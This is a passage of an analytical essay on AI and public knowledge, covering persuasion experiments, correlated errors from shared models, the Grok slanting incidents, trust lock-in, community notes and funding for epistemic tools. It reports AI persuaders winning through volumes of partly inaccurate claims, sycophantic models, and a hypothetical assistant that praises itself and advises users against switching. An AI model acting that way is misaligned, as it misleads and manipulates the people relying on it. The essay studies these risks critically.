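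Everyone except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 workers and debaters had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

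In a further experiment that measured behaviour, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither effect on giving was detectable after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

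A single conversation therefore matters most shortly before a decision, such as in the last week of a campaign. Even then, the campaign would have to get people to talk, whereas these participants had volunteered for a paid study and chatted for a median of 14 minutes. A primary advisor's users come back of their own accord, and each conversation could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. This repeated influence is closer to what Barnes feared, and none of these experiments tested it.

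Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and states could get better systems than their rivals. Or everyone could have the same systems, and power would go to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also have the opposite effect by helping a small charity compete with a large one.

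### Same answers, same mistakes

A model can do harm at scale without persuading anyone of anything in particular. Suppose five people each ask a different advisor a yes-or-no question, each advisor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

If all five people ask the same model and it gives them the same answer, their majority is right only 70% of the time. On average 3.5 of the five are right in both cases, so sharing a model reduces accuracy for groups that pool their opinions, such as juries, committees and electorates, but not for people who decide alone.

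Relying on copies of one model also removes disagreement as a warning sign of error. Five independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time all agree on about 17% of questions, and when they do, they are right 98.6% of the time. Five copies of one model always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. The independent advisors are all wrong on about one question in 400, compared with three in ten for the copies. A committee whose members had all privately asked the same assistant might take their agreement as strong confirmation.

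Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. The research on sycophancy suggests that many companies' models share a tendency to side with the user, though it doesn't show that they fail on the same questions. Models may also become more alike over time. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* points out that what models write becomes training data for later models, which can then repeat earlier errors.

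### Slanted models and private advantages

The best-known cases of altered behaviour involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. In July, after further changes, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok. Musk, who considers Wikipedia left-wing, promoted Grokipedia as an alternative.

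The Grok incidents show how quickly a few lines of instructions can change a widely used system's answers to everyone. They are poor evidence of how well slanting works, because the slant was so crude that users noticed it almost at once. Grokipedia differs in that its owner announced a point of view and readers can compare its articles with Wikipedia's. Slanting would be much harder to detect in an assistant that only left out one side's best argument.

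Forethought suggests that a company might slant a model's answers unintentionally, by training it on something like the company's own profits without considering how this would bias the answers. It also notes that changing the behaviour of many AI systems at once could be much easier than changing that many people or organisations. A newspaper owner who wants a slant needs editors and reporters to go along, and some may refuse or talk to a rival.

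A group has an information advantage if it keeps the best forecasts secret. It can use them to make better investments or time its political moves, then spend the gains on better forecasts. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration. In an August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden argued that if the tools became powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they could check one another. Testing a public chatbot for bias would not address this problem, because the group's tools are private.

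### How trust locks in

Trust lock-in is trust in an undeserving tool that sustains itself because the tool is already widely used. Forethought considers it one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress in these tools, alongside epistemic misalignment. Combined with Barnes's account of the assistant, it could happen like this:

1. A mediocre tool arrives before its rivals and does well on questions that users can check.
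2. Users start to trust it on questions they can't check.
3. Other people take its popularity as a sign that it is reliable, and adopt it too.
4. The tool praises itself and runs down its competitors, perhaps only because its maker trained it to increase sales.
5. A better tool appears. Users ask the old one whether to switch, and it advises them to stay.

Suppose the old and new tools are both right on 95% of the questions that users can check, such as recipes and train times. On questions users can't check, the old tool is right 60% of the time and the new one 80%. Anyone who tries both will see no difference in accuracy, and the old tool has the advantage of familiarity. To learn that the new tool is more accurate, users would need help from someone with access to the right answers.

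Lock-in can happen even when society has many sources, if each person effectively has only one. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a piece of speculative fiction, people fall into self-reinforcing cycles of belief overseen by AIs. Barnes likewise described isolated groups that keep their children away from other groups' AIs for fear of manipulation.

Forethought doubts that delaying tools that aren't yet good enough would help, because some tool will come first regardless, and if careful developers hold back, a careless one may take that place. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that careful developers can tell whether their own tool deserves trust. In areas with no ground truth they may be unable to, and their tool could then cause the same lock-in despite their good intentions.

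### Outside checks

Finnveden wanted the institutions that check AI systems to have a range of political affiliations, and the published reports to include the results of AI lie-detection tests. The mix matters because a friendly evaluator has reason to excuse a slant and a hostile one has reason to exaggerate it. If both report the same slant, neither side can easily dismiss it.

He also wanted companies to publish the rules their models follow. After the incident in May 2025, xAI began posting Grok's standing instructions online, where anyone can spot a suspicious new line. But a slant that comes from training doesn't appear in those instructions, and published rules don't prove that a model follows them. Evaluators would still have to run flip tests on the model's behaviour.

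Forethought wants an audit trail for tools that tell people what is true, so that outsiders can inspect it when people dispute whether a tool deserves trust. It thinks lock-in matters most for misinformation trackers. Building a good tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over development, the main requirement becomes computing power, which anyone with money can buy. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but small budgets focus on evaluating larger organisations' tools, which could cost less than building their own.

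Audits of the leading companies would miss some persuasive systems. The small open model in the 2025 experiments became as persuasive as a leading commercial one, and its users can run it without a company's permission and remove its safeguards. Defences that work on the content, whoever produced it, would also cover these systems.

### Notes that need approval from both sides

Community notes on X are such a defence. Users write a correction or add missing context to a misleading post, and other users rate the note. X shows it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so an owner or a majority can't simply outvote everyone else. For example, if 1,000 left-leaning raters approved a note and 100 right-leaning raters rejected it, X shouldn't display it, even though 91% of raters approved.

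By late 2025, bots were writing some of these notes, under the same human approval process. Forethought considered it proven that bots can write notes people find helpful, at least for some kinds of misleading posts. It estimated the cost at 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers, and proposed extending notes to the whole internet.

Speed is the main attraction of bot-written notes. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, a note that appears after 12 hours misses 75% of the views, and one that appears after an hour misses 11%. However, a bot speeds up only the writing, and raters still need time. Most notes that people propose on X never get enough approval to appear, and the requirement that raters agree makes this especially likely on the most divisive subjects.

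To avoid the wait for readers' ratings, Forethought suggests that software predict which notes will win broad approval and display them immediately, then check the predictions against the actual ratings. Until those ratings arrive, whoever trains the predictor would decide which notes readers see, which would bring back some of the concentrated influence that notes are meant to prevent. The platform's owner can also change the rules or end the scheme.

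Agreement across political lines tests fairness more than truth. Both sides may share a mistake, and participants in the 2026 persuasion study were bad at noticing false claims. Raters might do better, since they can follow a note's sources before voting, but a bot that learned to write notes that win approval could also learn to sound convincing to everyone. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of approved notes against primary sources.

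### Competition and the value of a good shared answer

One objection to this concern is that people can switch assistants. Several companies offer capable ones, opening a new account takes minutes, and journalists are eager to expose bias in competing products. Competition does seem to limit crude slanting, because a business can't rely on an assistant that brings up South African politics when a customer asks about a refund.

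Competition protects less well against faults that users can't see. People in the 2026 study barely noticed inaccurate claims, and many users prefer an assistant that flatters them. Switching also doesn't help if other companies' models make the same mistake, and competition could reward a slant that suits customers' politics. Competition is therefore a weak replacement for evaluators, though it protects users better when evaluators expose hidden faults.

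Another objection is that sharing an accurate source is a gain. If the model in the earlier example were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, five people who all used it would do better than the majority of five independent advisors (84%), and far better than any one advisor. A common set of facts could also make it easier for political opponents to argue about what to do. But a majority of twenty-five independent advisors, each right 70% of the time, would be correct about 98% of the time, so a shared model would have to be more accurate than that to beat such a large and varied group.

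Most people don't have 25 independent advisors, and for everyday questions a shared model that is right 90% of the time is probably better than what they would otherwise use. The danger is the other 10%, when all its users are wrong together and are less likely to meet someone who knows better. Society can have most of the benefit and still catch those errors if some people, such as scientists, reporters and official statisticians, keep finding things out without the model.

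## What holds the proposals back as models improve

Few of the tools and checks proposed for AI exist in finished form, and the main reason has changed as models have improved. One way to follow this change is to look for the bottleneck, the input that would most improve the result if there were more of it.

Suppose a team builds a fact-checker for newspaper readers. The model checks some share of claims correctly, the product presents some share of those checks clearly and in time, and some share of readers use and believe it. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of claims on which a typical reader benefits. The figures below are invented.

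| Stage | Model | Product | Readers | Result | Where 10 more points would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% | Model (adds 1.2 points) |
| Strong model | 80% | 30% | 40% | 9.6% | Product (adds 3.2 points) |
| Strong model, finished product | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32.4% | Readers (adds 8.1 points) |

With the weak model, raising the share of readers by ten points would add only 0.6 points to the result, because the tool helps them so little. A better model therefore makes the other inputs more valuable, but it doesn't increase them.

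### How the bottleneck moved

In Forethought's view, the main bottleneck shifted from model quality towards development effort between 2024 and April 2026. Forethought was fairly confident that developers could build a number of very useful applications with existing models but hadn't done so.

That judgement fits forecasting well, since one person used existing models to build the bot that won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in less than 150 hours of work. It fits cited reports less well, because leading models still often cite pages that don't support their claims. A team building an evidence service would still spend much of its effort working around the model's limitations.

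Prototypes have become quick to make. Participants in the *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* built nine projects in eight hours. The slower work that follows is finding users, deciding what a good answer looks like and fixing the cases where the tool fails.

Forethought expects the bottleneck to shift again, this time to computing power, as AI takes over more of this development. An organisation with a large computing budget could then have AI do the engineering, product design and experiments, and perhaps decide what to research next. It would need computing power to run the AI equivalents of human researchers, carry out their experiments and possibly train specialised models. The best tools might therefore come from whoever can afford the most computing power.

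Forethought also expects tools to face obstacles that money alone wouldn't remove: getting people to adopt them, earning trust, and the lack of ground truth on many subjects. It thinks most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the underlying model's general good sense. The lack of ground truth starts to matter when developers try to make a tool excellent and can't tell which changes are improvements.

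Forethought argues that these points hold whether AI automates research and development completely or only makes human researchers much faster. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a tool takes 100 weeks to develop, with 80 spent on software and experiments and 20 on experts grading its answers. If AI makes the software and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 weeks, and grading accounts for 71% of the time. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the project still takes about 21 weeks. Most of the time savings come well before full automation, and the time experts need for grading limits any further savings.

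This is why Forethought suggests collecting expert judgements now. Someone who wants to automate a kind of research could also record researchers' internal discussions, which nobody will be able to recreate later.

The bottleneck also depends on the application. Forecasting tools already attract investment and can win users with a visible track record, so Forethought thinks the most useful contribution may be data, such as models trained only on material from before a certain date. For a tool that tracks misinformation, the main difficulty is earning the trust of people who disagree. With tools for conceptual research, Forethought worries that people could adopt them too easily, before anyone knows whether they help. In that case, more users would make the result worse. My fact-checker table can't show this effect because it counts only correct checks.

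### Which projects stay useful

Finnveden's advice in his August 2024 essay for Forethought amounts to two tests of whether a project will last. The first is whether the project gains from more computing power instead of relying on built-in human knowledge. The second is whether companies already have strong reasons to do the same work.

A literature tool made mostly of carefully written prompts fails both. Ought's placebo procedure encoded how its staff read a medical trial, and later models could attempt the whole task without it. Companies also sell such tools. But some of the work behind the prompts could last longer. Ought had experts write correct answers for its test papers, and anyone can use such answers to test a new model.

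A forecasting benchmark does much better on computation. Software can write and settle questions in bulk, so a larger budget yields more of them for testing and training. Finnveden also thought a good benchmark could motivate developers for a long time. But a new accuracy benchmark does worse on the industry test now than it did in 2024. By early 2026, Coefficient Giving wanted a strong case for any new test of accuracy, because ForecastBench, Metaculus and others already ran them. Its *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, gave higher priority to benchmarks of whether forecasting tools answer questions that matter to a decision.

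An independent evaluator of AI truthfulness passes the industry test most clearly, since no company earns money by publishing evidence that its own assistant misleads people. More computation would let an evaluator run more pairs of questions that differ only in whose interests they touch, but it wouldn't establish a reputation for fairness, and people may still have to settle disputed answers. Finnveden devised these tests for technical projects and put evaluators in his other category of work, on spreading and trusting AI's findings, so a middling score on the computation test counts for little against them.

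He thought short-lived work could still have value. A demonstration of a good AI forecaster might persuade governments and AI companies to prepare, even if its methods were soon obsolete, and the people who built it would be better placed to improve the next one. But he wasn't sure that a specialised demonstration would persuade anyone, because people's expectations might depend more on their general impression of how clever the latest model is.

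### Why early choices might last

If tools improved steadily whatever anyone did, there would be little reason to hurry. Finnveden and Forethought think that early choices could persist, for reasons that fit together roughly like this:

1. People's beliefs are worse than the available evidence and technology allow, partly because political and self-serving incentives distort them. Better AI won't remove those incentives.
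2. People often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough.
3. People with poor information and poor tools have trouble seeing which methods lead to the truth. Good tools therefore help people choose better tools, and bad ones hinder them.
4. Early AI systems influence later ones, because they shape what users expect and what companies can sell.
5. A good or bad start therefore tends to continue.

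The claim about incentives is hard to dispute. The claim that people choose the truth when they can see it is less certain, given how many users preferred a sycophantic assistant, though those users rarely saw the choice clearly. Most people in Bo and colleagues' experiment noticed no difference between the sycophantic chatbot and the other one, which supports the claim that people can't easily recognise a better tool. In a January 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden concluded that a bad enough situation might not correct itself, because people might lack the judgement to switch.

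In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought supports the loop with historical examples. It cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as periods when good reasoning led to more of it. Its examples of bad reasoning reinforcing itself are cults that make members cut off doubting relatives, and Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. These cases show that such loops exist, but people remember them because the loops kept going, so they are weak evidence of how often a bad start corrects itself.

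Forethought concedes that several forces push back:

- **Effort.** Someone who distorts the truth needs willing helpers, and the distortion can provoke opposition. Keeping standards high also takes work, and people have less reason to bother when things are going well.
- **Adaptation.** When people get better at spotting deception, deceivers become subtler. When information gets worse, people trust it less and find new ways to check it.
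- **Natural limits.** Some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, which limits how good beliefs can get. People also aren't endlessly suggestible, and they can compare what they hear with events or with what other countries say.

Forethought expects AI to weaken all of these except the upper limit. Automated labour could replace the reluctant helpers, and AI could change the information people receive faster than institutions can respond. People who get most of their information through their own AI might also have less contact with outside sources.

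The argument about speed is the least convincing, because defenders can use AI too. Bots already write community notes, though how quickly the notes appear still depends on human raters. Forethought itself points out that some tools favour defenders. If readers routinely traced claims to their sources, politicians might use more evasive language, but they would still struggle to fake a source.

Recent episodes also suggest that correction depends on whether people can see the fault. OpenAI withdrew the obviously flattering GPT-4o update within days, yet one of its later models was still very sycophantic. Early choices are most likely to persist where users can't see the fault, so the argument for acting early is strongest there.

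### Who builds and pays for the tools

Some builders are businesses, including Elicit, FutureSearch and the forecasting start-ups, but much of the other work depends on a few donors. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a 12-week programme, the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, for people building tools for reasoning and coordination. FLF offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 to scope and pilot a project with advice from experts, and said the fellowship could be decisive in averting existential risk.

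There is little public evidence so far of what the projects achieved. In a comment under one of Forethought's articles, someone apparently writing for FLF said that several projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and that FLF hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships. That these projects continued is an early sign in their favor, but the comment gave no figures for users or results.

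A reader in the exchange also feared that, even if the underlying models were perfectly fair, half the public would see them as biased to the left and the other half as biased to the right. The reader proposed building a separate model for these projects and publishing all its training data. Outsiders could then look for a slant, but most users couldn't inspect the data themselves and would have to trust someone who had. A small project would also struggle to keep such a model as capable as the leading ones.

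FLF followed the fellowship with a competition in summer 2026, offering about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of evidence. Entrants had to help people reason about the origins of Covid-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. On Covid-19, FLF pointed to a $100,000 debate in which two people argued for 15 hours. Both judges decided that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, but six statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Evidently, people who share all the evidence can still disagree enormously about how to weigh it, and finding evidence faster won't resolve that disagreement.

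FLF's judging criteria resemble Finnveden's computation test. FLF asked whether an entry would improve with better AI or more computing power, and whether other teams could build on it. It also said the hard problems lay in method, workflow and usability as well as in model capabilities.

Larger funders have been less steady. Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8–10 million through its call for proposals, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It stopped taking applications in early February 2026, and later that month said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. A March funding notice, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), lists AI for epistemics among the subjects on which Coefficient would support courses,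 fellowships and events.

Other grants are much smaller. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes awards of $1,000 to $10,000, made with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The second round supported 24 builders, some working on related subjects. Grants of this size suit a period when a prototype takes a day to build, but they would buy very little if computing became the main constraint. For that reason, Forethought wants AI companies, governments and major philanthropists to take an interest before then.

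### Would better models deliver all this anyway?

The strongest reason to doubt that these projects need special support is that general progress in AI has already delivered so much. Deep-research agents took over much of the work Ought had designed by hand. Metaculus estimated that building a good forecasting scaffold puts a team only about nine months ahead of people who wait for better models. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to keep reducing invented facts and to make research assistants more reliable, because customers want both.

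Coefficient Giving argued that companies would have less reason to fix subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. One of its suggested evaluations would test whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. A customer can use an assistant for years without noticing that it would fail this test. Coefficient Giving hoped that publishing such results on a regularly updated website would push companies to compete on them.

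Models may also improve at building technology and analysing policy at different rates. Finnveden observed that people building technology usually get quicker feedback, can use more precise mathematical models and can work on one part at a time, whereas people analysing policy have to combine messy evidence from many fields and allow for political bias. He acknowledged exceptions to all of this, but thought the differences were large enough for one ability to advance ahead of the other.

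Even if a model has the right abilities, its outputs might not reveal what it has learned. Finnveden imagined an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop excellent methods and interesting ideas about the world, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. Uncovering those methods and ideas would take separate research on how to elicit and check a model's knowledge. This is a reason to do that research, but only a weak reason for outsiders to do it, because AI companies already do some of it.

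Outside projects carry their own risk, because a benchmark or a set of training questions might speed up AI in general. Coefficient Giving took this risk seriously but judged the overall effect more likely to be good, given the modest sums and the focus on using models well. That judgement would need revisiting if funders began spending on the scale Forethought recommends.

The objection is persuasive against another literature tool or forecasting scaffold, unless an important decision falls within the few months gained by building the tool. Forethought thinks this could easily happen if AI advances quickly, because the order in which abilities arrive would then matter a great deal. The objection has much less force against an independent evaluator, because a company with a better model would still be judging its own work.
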